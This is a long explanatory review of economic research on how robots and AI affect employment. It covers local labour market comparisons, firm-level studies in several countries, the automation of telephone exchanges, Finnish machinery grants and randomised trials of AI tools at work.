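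Applying an estimate to a later period is also risky, partly because a forecaster has to predict how many robots firms will buy. Acemoglu and Restrepo considered a Boston Consulting Group scenario in which the world's robot stock would quadruple in the decade to 2025. That would have meant 5.25 more robots per thousand American workers and an employment rate about 1 percentage point lower. But in 2023 the United States had 295 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and roughly 13 million such workers, which implies a total of around 380,000 robots. This entire stock was about 2.4 robots per thousand workers in the whole economy, less than half the increase in the scenario. A forecast based on the scenario would therefore have greatly overstated job losses, even if the estimated effect per robot was right.

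### AI and computing jobs in US areas, 2000–2020

The robot studies provide little direct evidence about AI, because the definition of an industrial robot excludes it. Economists have since applied the same study design to AI, but they have had to find something other than robots to count.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) measured AI adoption by employment growth in 19 occupations, including data scientists, statisticians, programmers and web developers. They reasoned that a firm using AI needs staff who can handle data and specialised software. They compared the 722 commuting zones over two decades, 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. To avoid the influence of local booms, they predicted each area's adoption from its mix of industries in 1980 and the national growth of these occupations in 188 industries.

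If the number of these workers grew by 1% of an area's initial employment, the area's employment rate fell by about 1.6 points relative to other areas. In an area where half the population works, that is a net loss of about three jobs for each additional computing or data job. Low-skilled and production workers lost the most, while employment rose in science and engineering occupations and among the highest-paid tenth. Three-quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force, as with robots.

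Exposure did not predict changes in employment between 1980 and 2000, and the result held when the researchers excluded the 10% of industries where AI-related jobs grew fastest. Excluding those industries helps separate areas that use AI from areas that produce it.

The main doubt about Bonfiglioli and colleagues' study is whether it measured AI at all. The 19 occupations they counted include network administrators and computer support staff, whose numbers can grow in a firm that uses no machine learning. They report that counting only data scientists gave the same pattern, and that controlling for investment in computers and software made little difference. These checks help, but many data scientists in this period did ordinary statistical work.

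The result also depends heavily on the prediction from national trends. A direct comparison of local AI adoption and employment gives an effect of only about −0.24, less than a sixth as large. The researchers attribute the gap to local booms, which lead firms to adopt AI and hire more people at the same time. They calculate that to overturn the result, their instrument, exposure, would need a direct effect on employment, separate from AI, about 60% as large as the effect they attribute to AI. A smaller direct effect could still make the estimate much too large.

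Comparisons between local labour markets suggest that AI slowed job creation in the United States. However, a difference between local markets cannot by itself show that job creation slowed nationally, and the comparisons do not include a model-based national estimate.

### AI-adopting firms and the national effect

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) used a survey of firms rather than a count of workers. In 2021 the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses and factories. Huang averaged the five adoption rates in each of 47 industries and assumed they were all zero in 2010. The average was only 6% even in the leading industry, data processing and hosting. As in the robot study, the instrument was based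 on adoption in Europe and each area's industries before the technology spread, here in 1990.

Between 2010 and 2021, the employment rate of people aged 16 to 65 fell by 1.25 percentage points more in an area at the 75th percentile of AI exposure than in one at the 25th. This is about 0.75 points for each additional AI-adopting firm per thousand, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 1.35 points.

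This effect is surprisingly large. Suppose an area has 1,000 firms with 20 workers each and an employment rate of 70%. It then has about 28,600 people of working age, so 0.75 points of the employment rate is more than 200 jobs. The score averages five technologies, so an increase of one firm per thousand could mean that five firms each adopted one of them. Even then, the effect is about 43 jobs per adopting firm, or twice the firm's workforce.

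AI-adopting firms may be much larger than average, and some of the losses may occur at their competitors or in local shops. Even so, the size of the effect suggests that the score may also reflect other changes in the same industries. Huang controlled for robots and Chinese imports and found no relationship between exposure and employment growth from 1980 to 2010, but neither check rules out another change that began after 2010.

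Huang then used a model of trading areas, similar to the one for robots, to estimate the national effect, which depends on how much money AI saves. For savings below 30%, one more AI-adopting firm per thousand changes the national employment rate by between −0.20 and 0.15 points. Small savings reduce employment because AI displaces workers without making anyone much richer. With savings of 27%, the main assumption, the employment rate rises by 0.14 points. The same local losses are therefore compatible with either a national loss or gain.

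The 27% saving comes from experiments in which people used chatbots for writing or customer service. Huang recognises that it may be too high for the older technologies in the survey. Lower savings would make a national loss more likely.

The model's other results are harder to believe. Under the main assumption, one more AI-adopting firm per thousand raises the country's output by 5.45% and income from profits and capital by almost 30%. Five more firms per thousand, still a small fraction of the adoption rate in the leading industry, would raise output by more than a quarter. Employment rises in the model because income rises, so if the gain in income is too large, the gain in jobs probably is too. Even with the smallest savings, output rises by 2.3%, which suggests the problem is not limited to one assumption.

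The robot model assumed savings of 30% and produced a national loss, while Huang's assumes savings of 27% and produces a gain. The technologies and local estimates differ, and Huang's model adds a fixed cost for firms that adopt AI. Neither set of area data can show whether its model gets the national effect right, so a forecaster who cites either figure needs to defend the model as well as the local evidence.

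The two American AI studies also differ on who lost work. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that people aged 25 to 44 accounted for almost 90% of the loss and that those over 45 were largely unaffected. Huang found that the losses fell on people aged 16 to 25 and over 46. The different periods studied might explain some of this, but a more likely reason is that growth in computing jobs and adoption reported by firms measure different things. Both studies found that exposed areas lost employment, but these differences make that agreement weaker evidence than it first appears.

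### Digital technologies in European regions

Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, found the opposite sign for a much broader group of technologies. They studied 320 regions in 32 European countries from 2012 to 2019. They sorted about 190,000 groups of related patents into 40 technologies, such as machine learning, 3D printing, mobile payments and e-learning, and used a language model to measure how closely the patents matched descriptions of different industries. In the employment estimates, they left out European patents to reduce the influence of European conditions on the measure.

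For each standard deviation of additional exposure, a region's employment rate rose by 0.96 points relative to other regions. High-skilled and low-skilled employment both rose, though the low-skilled gain was only weakly significant. Middle-skilled employment fell by 0.3 points. Information, professional and administrative services gained jobs, while manufacturing, finance and agriculture lost some.

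When Prytkova and colleagues separated the technologies, they found that machine learning and industrial robots were among those that reduced total employment. The European results for these technologies are therefore in the same direction as the American ones. The researchers argue that studies of AI or robots alone leave out the jobs created by the digital technologies firms adopt alongside them.

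That could matter for forecasts, since a firm that buys an AI system may also need new databases, sensors and online services. But technologies that arrive together are hard to separate, and 320 regions are limited evidence for telling 40 of them apart. Like other exposure scores, the patent measure leaves out how many employers use a technology.

All three studies cover AI from before ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. The European data end in 2019, and the American data end in 2020 and 2021. Most systems in use then classified images, recognised speech, recommended products or made predictions from company data. Few could write a report or a working program, so the studies cannot show what happens to an area's office workers when their employers can buy software that does both.

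## What do comparisons between firms show?

Researchers who study local areas have to estimate how much automation a place has from its mix of industries. Those who study firms can often use customs records, surveys or invoices to see which firms bought robots or AI, and when. In most studies of robots, the firms that bought them went on to employ more people than other firms did. This finding is compatible with the job losses in American areas with many robots, though the two seem to conflict.

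An automating firm can outgrow other firms even if automation reduces employment overall. It may have been growing anyway, since successful firms are more likely to buy robots. It may also have taken customers from its competitors.

### Sales taken from rivals

Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, of whom 200 work for firms that buy robots and 800 work for rivals. The robots lower the adopters' costs, so they cut prices, win orders and take on 10% more people. The rivals lose orders and cut 4% of their staff:

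adopters: 200 × 10% = 20 more jobs

rivals: 800 × 4% = 32 fewer jobs

industry: 20 − 32 = −12 jobs

Employment at the adopters grew by 14 percentage points more than at their rivals, yet the industry lost 1.2% of its jobs. Adding more firms to the sample would not reveal the loss, because the robots also affected the comparison group. A large gap does not prove a loss, either. If the rivals had cut only 2% of their staff, or 16 jobs, the industry would have gained 4 jobs and the gap would still have been 12 points.

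Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found a similar pattern in France. They used a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files to identify which of 55,390 manufacturing firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 did, but those firms employed 20% of manufacturing workers. Hours worked grew by 10.9% more at the adopters than at other firms in the same industry and area, after controlling for initial size and productivity.

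To measure losses at rivals, the three economists calculated how much of each firm's market belonged to competitors with robots. Firms in the same main industry sell different mixes of products, so some faced more of this competition than others. A firm lost 2.5% of its employment relative to similar firms if competitors with robots held 10 percentage points more of its market.

They then added up the gains and losses. Large firms gained less from robots than small ones, so when they gave more weight to large firms and accounted for competition, adopters grew by only 3.5%. Since adopters employed a fifth of the workers, that added 0.7% to employment in the average industry. Losses at competitors subtracted 3.9%, leaving a net loss of 3.2%.

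The size of this loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the loss from a 10-point increase in competition runs from about 0.4% to 4.6%. At the low end, competitors' losses would subtract only about 0.6% from industry employment, and the adopters' gains would cancel them out. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries, so it is not an estimate for the whole French economy.

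Studies of other countries have also found job losses at rivals. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. It estimates that when firms with robots make half of an industry's sales, the other firms have 10% fewer jobs than they would have had without robots. Firms without robots also became more likely to close. *Robots and Work* reports that in American manufacturing between 2010 and 2022, employment rose by 15% at plants that adopted robots, relative to similar plants, and fell at plants that didn't, with a negligible effect on the industry as a whole.

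### Growing firms buy robots

The Spanish survey also shows how much adopters can differ from other firms. Firms that started using robots between 1990 and 1998 increased their employment by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while firms that never used them cut theirs by more than 20%. This comparison includes only firms that answered the survey every year, about 25 adopters and 63 others. Before they had any robots, the adopters produced more than the other firms, both in total and per worker.

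Koch and colleagues therefore gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand, and compared how employment changed in the two groups. They estimated that robots raised a firm's employment by about 10%. But this method can account only for differences that the survey recorded. If a parts supplier wins a five-year contract from a car maker, it may buy robots and hire people at the same time. The estimated effect of robots would then include jobs that came from the contract.

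*Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found a clear sign of this selection among Dutch firms. Those that automated grew faster than those that did not, yet their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. Suppose an automating firm's employment grew by 5% a year before it automated and 3% a year afterwards, while employment at other firms grew by 2% a year throughout. After automating, the firm's growth rate was 1 percentage point higher than other firms' but 2 points lower than its own earlier rate. Which comparison is closer to the effect of automation depends on whether the firm would have kept growing at 5% without automating.

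### Foreign competitors

An instrumental variable is a better way to deal with selection. *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) uses one to study French manufacturers between 1995 and 2017. It covers a much broader range of equipment than robots alone, including conveyor systems and computer-controlled machine tools.

Many French firms import such equipment from suppliers they have used for years. If a German toolmaker improves its machines, it gains customers across Europe, and its existing French customers have a reason to automate that does not depend on their own sales. Aghion and his co-authors used suppliers' success in other European countries to predict which French firms would automate more.

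Among firms that imported such equipment, 10% more automation raised employment by about 3.7%. Their domestic competitors lost jobs, as in the studies of robots. Yet when the researchers compared whole industries, 10% more automation raised employment by about 9.3%. It is surprising that the industry figure is larger, given the competitors' job losses. New firms account for part of the difference, since the industry figure falls to 5.9% when the comparison includes only firms that existed throughout.

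Foreign trade probably explains why the industries gained jobs. Employment rose with automation in industries that competed with imports, but automation had no significant effect in industries that faced little foreign competition. Aghion and colleagues conclude that customers switched from foreign products to French ones. These job gains, like the export gains of highly automated countries, are therefore poor evidence about employment worldwide.

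The French studies' results may also differ because the studies covered different machines. A robot that welds car bodies replaces a welder, while a better machine tool may make its operator more productive. Robots were only a small part of the equipment that Aghion and his co-authors studied, so their results don't rule out industry-wide job losses from robots.

### Workers at automating firms

A firm can grow while some of its employees do worse. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) linked Dutch customs data to tax records for 333,000 people who worked in industry between 2009 and 2020. Only 218 of the 46,914 firms adopted robots, but those firms employed 6.8% of the workers.

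Total hours worked at firms that adopted robots rose by 4.3% relative to comparable firms. But existing employees' hours fell by about 2%, so the growth came from new hires. At firms that did not adopt robots, hours fell by 6% for each standard deviation increase in their competitors' robot use.

At firms that adopted robots, hourly wages fell by 5.4% for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by 3.4% for everyone else. Much of this was selection, since in jobs that robots could not do, these firms had employed people with higher earning potential before they bought robots. When the researchers followed the same people over time, the gain shrank to 1.5% and the loss to about 1%, and the loss was no longer statistically significant. Routine blue-collar workers still fell behind colleagues at the same firm by 2.3%.

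The study found only weak effects on whether existing workers kept a job. Acemoglu and his co-authors think strict Dutch dismissal rules are part of the reason, so the losses might be larger in a country where layoffs are easier.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) found clearer losses in the same country. It measured firms' spending on automation of all kinds, in services as well as manufacturing. After a firm automated, its existing workers became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost wages worth 9% of one year's earnings, mainly because they worked fewer days. Older workers and those at smaller firms lost more. Workers had no such losses when their firms invested in computers. If an automating firm replaced the workers who left, its total employment would not show their losses.

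### AI adopters in Denmark

Researchers have begun to study AI adopters in the same way. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a September paper from Denmark's central bank, matched an official survey of firms' technology use to a register of every wage payment in the country. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, dropped its questions about AI in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them, so the economists could identify the firms that first used AI in 2023 and follow their employment month by month. *Prompting Change*, an earlier version presented in June, covered about 4,000 firms with 800,000 workers.

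The adopters were larger than other firms and employed more people in occupations exposed to AI. To avoid comparing unlike firms directly, Bonin and her co-authors took these steps:

1. They estimated the path that each firm's employment was following in 2021 and 2022.
2. They extended that path and measured how far the firm later departed from it.
3. They compared the departures of adopters with those of non-adopters in the same industry and month.

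Two years after adoption, adopters had fallen about 6% further below their expected paths than non-adopters had. By late 2025 the gap was about 11%. This means adopters grew more slowly than expected, not that they cut 11% of their staff.

The entire gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15% below trend by late 2025. Larger adopters stayed on trend, although they moved towards occupations less exposed to AI. The smaller firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Across all adopters, employment was about 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below in the others, and wages did not respond.

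Bonin and colleagues say that they do not claim to have found a causal effect. They write that a firm's overall strategy probably determines both whether it uses AI and how many people it employs. For example, a company that has decided to spend less on staff may buy AI tools as part of that plan.

Another reason for caution is that the paths were estimated from years when firms were recovering from the pandemic. Suppose a firm grew by 6% a year in 2021 and 2022, had 100 employees at the end of 2022, and grew by 2% a year in the next three years. It would have 106 employees at the end of 2025, 11% below the 119 expected from its path, even though it never shrank. If the adopters had a bigger temporary boom than the non-adopters, the method would show a steadily widening gap even if AI had no effect.

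The gap did widen steadily. Adopters and non-adopters both stayed close to their paths before 2023, which is little reassurance because the researchers fitted the paths to those years. The larger fall in exposed occupations is better evidence that AI played a part, though employers may also have hired unusually many programmers and other exposed workers in 2021 and 2022. Differences in size or pay do not seem to explain the gap. In the June version, giving more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in such respects raised the estimated shortfall from 8% to 14%.

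Bonin and her co-authors also tested whether they could have detected the shortfall from annual company accounts, which most studies of adoption use. For the same firms, the accounts gave a range from about −8% to +5%. That range includes both a 6% shortfall and no effect, so a researcher with only the accounts could easily have reported that AI made no difference to employment.

The economists found no visible effect on national employment because the adopters that shrank employ too few people. If small adopters employed 3% of the workforce, for example, a 15% shortfall in their employment would amount to less than 0.5% of all jobs, even if none of the people they failed to hire found work elsewhere. Industries more exposed to AI lost employment, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of that pattern. The rest arises because these industries contain more firms that were shrinking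 whether or not they used AI. Comparing only industries could therefore overstate the effect of AI adoption about fourfold.

### Foreign affiliates in 41 countries

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used far more data: 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. To infer which companies had adopted AI, they used advertisements for jobs that involve using generative AI, which produces text, code or images.

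A company that is not hiring places no advertisements, so this measure could reflect hiring rather than adoption. Chandar and Klein Teeselink used an instrumental variable and studied the companies' foreign affiliates instead of whole companies. A Polish subsidiary's access to AI tools may depend more on its American parent than on its own prospects, so this approach should reduce selection bias.

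The junior share of the workforce fell at affiliates of companies that adopted AI, relative to comparable affiliates of other companies, mostly because senior employment grew. There was also some evidence that total employment grew modestly. If an affiliate with 40 junior and 60 senior employees adds 10 senior ones, its junior share falls from 40% to about 36%, even though no junior employee has lost a job. A falling junior share is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs young people have lost.

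Correlating AI use with employment across the 41 countries would use one pair of figures per country, and any other difference between countries such as Poland and Singapore could distort the result. But two affiliates in Poland face the same central bank, labour laws and ageing population, so none of these can explain why one hires more senior staff than the other. Covering many countries then helps to show whether a result depends on conditions in one of them. The estimate still measures only the difference between adopters' affiliates and the others, so it would overstate the growth in senior jobs if adopters' affiliates hired experienced people away from the others.

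### Exposed occupations in American firms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied occupations within American firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They used online CVs to find which employees were building AI systems and what those systems did. They then measured how closely each system matched the tasks of the firm's other workers.

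An occupation can have high average exposure because AI affects all of its tasks a little or a few of them a lot. A chatbot that can handle most customer enquiries leaves a customer service agent with little else to do. A system that files expense reports gives an accountant more time for other work. An occupation's share of its firm's workforce fell by about 14%, for example from 10% to 8.6%, for each additional standard deviation of average exposure. The share rose by 8% for each additional standard deviation of variation in exposure between the occupation's tasks.

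Firms that used AI also grew faster, which offset most of the losses. Because exposed occupations are more common at these firms, the most exposed occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. AI could do little of food preparation workers' work, but they lost share because their employers used little AI and grew more slowly. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations across the whole economy would have hidden the substitution within firms.

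The offsetting growth is the less certain part of the result. Successful firms are more likely to use AI, so Hampole and colleagues' instrument for a firm's AI use was the growth of AI staff at the other companies it usually hires from. For instance, if Target employs more AI specialists, a company that often hires from Target will probably end up with some of them.

AI's estimated effect on firm growth became larger with the instrument. It should have become smaller if the only problem had been that growing firms adopt AI. Errors in measuring AI use could explain the increase. The instrument itself could also explain it, since companies that recruit from technologically advanced firms may grow quickly for other reasons. Some firms may also have grown by taking sales from rivals, in which case AI would have offset fewer of the job losses across the economy.

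### Why studies of AI adopters disagree

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found the opposite of the Danish result in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*. They linked payment records from Ramp, an American financial software company, to online career profiles for 21,559 firms. Among the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee, headcount was about 10% higher over the first two years after adoption, and entry-level headcount 12% higher, than at similar firms that later became heavy spenders but had not yet adopted AI. There was no detectable change at the other adopters.

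Selection could explain much of this, because the adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms. Comparing them with later adopters helps, but each firm still chose when to start. The definition of a heavy spender also favours growing firms, because it divides AI spending in the first three months by the number of employees before adoption. If a firm with 20 employees hires 10 more during those months and buys a subscription for everyone, its measured spending per employee is 50% higher than if it had hired nobody. The three economists write that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss", but growth at some firms cannot show that those predictions are wrong.

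The results probably differ in sign partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Kharazian and his co-authors compared fast-growing firms with other firms, while the Danish economists compared each firm's growth with its own earlier growth. A firm whose growth slows but still exceeds that of other firms can look successful by the first method but not by the second, as in the example of the automating Dutch firm. Selection may also be weaker in Denmark, where Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues found in *Who Adopts AI?* that adoption depended more on firms' size, digital infrastructure and educated staff than on their performance.

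Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, also found selection among 5,414 multinational firms. The early adopters of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had been hiring more people before it launched. To avoid this problem, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of scheduled contract reviews, which affected when firms adopted Copilot. They found that adoption reduced the hiring of technical staff by 29% a quarter but did not detectably change the number employed after a year.

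Results also depend on whether researchers count hires or employees. At the average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study, technical hiring would fall from about 55 people a quarter to 39. That drop of 16 hires a quarter equals about 0.2% of a workforce of 8,000. Large Danish adopters also kept their total employment on trend, so the two studies' findings are more consistent than their main figures suggest.

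Payroll data miss some labour, such as freelance work. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied companies that had hired freelancers through online marketplaces before ChatGPT appeared. Three years later, more than half of them spent nothing on such freelancers. The companies that had relied on freelancers most spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from this spending. Stevens warns that these findings do not show a fall in total demand for labour, and the companies' spending on freelancers may already have been changing before ChatGPT.

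Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues' study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment at the firms that adopted it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, found no effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, either for chatbot users or at firms that adopted the tools. At that point, the central bank's gap was still much smaller than it was in late 2025. The gap also came from firms not hiring people, which would not show up in the earnings of those who already had jobs.

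The technology has changed since most of these firms adopted it. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) examines AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It scores American public companies by how closely their share prices move with the use of agents. Each additional standard deviation of exposure predicted 3.2% lower growth in job advertisements over the next nine months, mainly for non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general predicted no significant change once the analysis accounted for agents. Share prices are an indirect measure, since a company's shares may fall when investors expect AI to help its competitors. The result is still a reason not to assume that agents will affect hiring the way the chatbots of 2023 did.

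Because of spillovers, the effect on the whole economy could be the opposite of any of these results. As Raymond and Dillon point out, firms that adopt AI may be taking business from competitors, but the people they do not hire may also find work elsewhere. Bonin and her co-authors suggested in June that this was happening in Denmark, with such people finding other jobs and employment doing well at firms that had never adopted AI.

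## What do natural experiments and randomised trials add?

Most firms that use AI or robots chose to do so, and it is hard to separate the technology's effects from the firms' reasons for choosing it. A natural experiment can avoid this problem because an event or rule outside the researchers' control gives a technology to some people, firms or places and not to others, for reasons unrelated to local employment. In a randomised trial, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the technology.

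The end of the bracero agreements was a natural experiment in the supply of workers. To learn how machines affect employment, researchers need a case where machines arrived for reasons unrelated to the local labour market. Its credibility depends on how well they can explain who decided the timing and why. If a company automates first in the towns where it cannot find staff, comparing those towns with others has the same fault as comparing ageing countries with young ones.

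### The automation of telephone exchanges

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, then began to install mechanical switches that let callers dial local calls themselves. By 1940, 60% of the telephones in its system had dials.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, relied on cities switching to dial telephones at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. The economists collected the dates from AT&T's archives and old newspapers. They studied cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole town usually switched at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940 and about 2,600 had not.

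Larger and richer cities were more likely to switch to automatic exchanges, partly because manual exchanges became very costly as the number of subscribers grew. A comparison of cities in 1940 alone would probably have shown that those with automatic exchanges were more prosperous, as countries with many robots often are. Feigenbaum and Gross instead followed each city through the censuses from 1910 to 1940 and allowed for larger and smaller cities developing differently. Before the switch, young women's employment had followed a similar trend in cities that were about to automate and in those that were not. AT&T might still have automated where it expected a shortage of workers, but controlling for predicted local job growth did not change the results.

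After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

### The women who lost their jobs

Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees from a genealogy website, which let them trace about 27,000 operators between censuses. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and compared both groups with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

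Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone operators than those from other cities, and about 4 points less likely to have any job. Few had found other work in the telephone industry. Those still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had.

Employment fell most among operators over 25. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working, which accounts for more than half of the operator jobs lost in this age group. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain, partly because many would have left work within ten years anyway.

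A government survey published in 1933 gives some idea of what happened in the shorter term. Of 78 displaced operators, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had found jobs in other industries. Many of the women had been unemployed in between and then earned less than before.

### The next generation

The estimates suggest that women who reached working age after the switch fared much better. Feigenbaum and Gross studied white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T hired most of its operators. The share of this group working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed, rising by 0.03 points.

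The second figure is much less precise than it looks, with a standard error of 0.43 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.81 to 0.87 points. For every 10,000 such women in a city, 66 operator jobs disappeared, and the interval covers anything from 81 fewer women in work to 87 more. Even if none of the lost jobs had been replaced, the study would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant fall in employment.

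The interval is also consistent with the next generation having done as badly as the existing operators. Among the existing operators, employment fell by almost half as much as operator jobs did. The same proportion among younger women would have lowered their employment rate by only about 0.3 points, well within the study's margin of error.

Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Some increase was inevitable, because shares must add up to 100%. But if the 1.5 points had been spread across the other occupations in proportion to their earlier shares, typing and secretarial work would have gained only about 0.2 points and restaurant work less than 0.1. Young women therefore seem to have moved into particular jobs that were growing,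 though these shares do not measure how many found no job.

Women aged 21 to 25 moved mainly into secretarial work, which paid about as much as operating a switchboard. Those aged 16 to 20 more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

### Why the two groups fared differently

An experienced operator had spent years learning skills that almost nobody except the telephone company would pay for. A 17-year-old who had never worked at a switchboard lost a job opportunity, but she had no such skills to lose and could learn to type instead. Turnover was also high, at up to 40% a year, so many women would have been operators only briefly.

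The productivity effect probably created few jobs for the younger women, because telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced dialling. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone.

"Answering the Call of Automation" suggests that employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before. A doctor who previously could not compete with the telephone company for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes. This is the reinstatement effect, although here the tasks were often old ones in a new setting.

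The evidence for this is indirect. Wages in the growing occupations did not clearly fall, which suggests demand for these workers rose, but the wage data cannot rule out changes of 10% in either direction. This pattern did not appear in restaurant work, where employers may have wanted more waitresses.

### Machinery grants in Finland

Governments create another kind of natural experiment when they help some firms buy machines. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) studies a programme, partly funded by the European Union, that supported small and medium-sized Finnish manufacturers between 1994 and 2018. A typical grant was €80,000 and covered 15% to 35% of the cost of equipment such as robots, laser cutters or computer-controlled machine tools.

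They compared firms that received a grant with firms that applied and were turned down. Both groups wanted new machines, so this comparison removes much of the difference between adopters and other firms. Officials rejected about 15% of applications, sometimes because the regional budget had run out or the applicant had missed a deadline. Other reasons for rejection, such as financial trouble, could themselves affect hiring. The three economists therefore used software to estimate each firm's chance of getting a grant from the officials' written evaluations, and compared successful and rejected applicants with similar chances.

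Employment at firms that won grants rose by 23% over about five years relative to firms that applied but did not win. The two groups had followed similar trends before applying. The mix of education and skills among workers did not change. *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), an earlier version of the study, calculated that a €100,000 grant created 2.3 jobs, at a cost of about €43,000 each.

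These results do not show that automation creates jobs, because most of the firms were not trying to automate. In their applications, 74% mentioned expansion and only 14% mentioned reasons to do with their workforce. A piston manufacturer, for example, bought a robot and a machine tool to make better pistons than its old equipment could.

The firms' accounts support the same conclusion. If the machines had taken over workers' tasks, revenue per worker should have risen and labour's share of revenue should have fallen. Neither changed detectably. The firms made and sold more, and hired more people to do so, so the displacement effect was probably small. A grant that helped a warehouse replace its packers with machines could instead reduce employment.

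Hirvonen and colleagues note that studies of investment subsidies and tax breaks in Britain and the United States also found higher employment and little change in productivity. These policies make all kinds of equipment cheaper, so the studies are better evidence about investment in general than about machines that replace people.

The Finnish result may also depend on how officials chose which firms received grants. They sometimes rejected applications that might harm local competitors, so nearby rivals probably lost fewer jobs than they would have under unrestricted automation. Rivals elsewhere in Finland or abroad could still have lost orders. The earlier version states that machines could replace labour across the whole economy even if the firms that buy them grow.

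### Trials of AI at work

Researchers can randomly assign an AI tool to half of a company's staff much more easily than they can randomly assign robots to companies. Random assignment removes the selection problem, so the company can learn how much the tool helps. A review by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials, where people usually complete a set task, and 15% to 30% in field experiments at real workplaces. Natural experiments generally show smaller gains, which the review attributes to the difficulty of fitting the tools into existing work.

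More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, but much professional work has unclear goals, depends on colleagues or requires knowledge of a particular project. If a tool halves the time for a task that takes a fifth of someone's week, it saves only 10% of the week. Some of the gains also came from people who submitted the AI's answer unchanged, which suggests that the tool could do that task without them. Most experiments used GPT-based models or tools designed for one type of work, so the results may not apply to newer systems that complete whole projects.

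These trials measured output, quality or time, not staffing, and a trial within one company often cannot measure AI's effect on staffing. Suppose a call centre gives a chatbot to 50 of its 100 agents, chosen by lottery, and finds that it needs ten fewer agents to handle the same calls. The company therefore does not replace the next ten agents who leave, five from each group. Both groups shrink by 10%, so comparing them shows no effect on employment, although the chatbot eliminated ten jobs.

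To measure AI's effect on staffing, researchers would have to randomise whole companies or branches and follow them long enough for staffing to change. A staggered rollout, in which different offices get a tool in different months, can serve the same purpose if managers do not choose the order according to workload. But the comparison ends when the last office gets the tool, which may be before any office has changed its hiring plans. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that traditional companies often reorganise very little even when individual workers become more productive.

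Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot, discussed earlier, comes closer to what a forecaster needs because it measured hiring itself and used contract dates that had little to do with companies' hiring plans.

Sudden losses of access to AI may also provide evidence. In spring 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. The authority's decision was unrelated to Italian employment, so it is a credible natural experiment for short-run changes in output. But few employers would hire a translator because a chatbot was unavailable for a month, especially if they expected it to return. Some users could also get round the block or use another tool. Outages of a few hours are even less informative about jobs.

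### From time saved to jobs

How saved time affects jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

Suppose a translation agency has 100 translators, who each translate one document a day. A trial finds that an AI tool lets each translate 1.25 documents a day, so the agency could produce its usual 100 documents with 80 people. If wages are its only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 20%.

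| Rise in sales for each 1% cut in price | Documents sold per day | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 112 | 89 |
| 1% | 125 | 100 |
| 2% | 156 | 125 |

(It takes about 22 successive cuts of 1% to lower a price by 20%, and the increases in sales compound.)

The same trial result is compatible with a loss of 11 jobs, no change or a gain of 25. The trial cannot show which is right because the agency kept its prices the same throughout.

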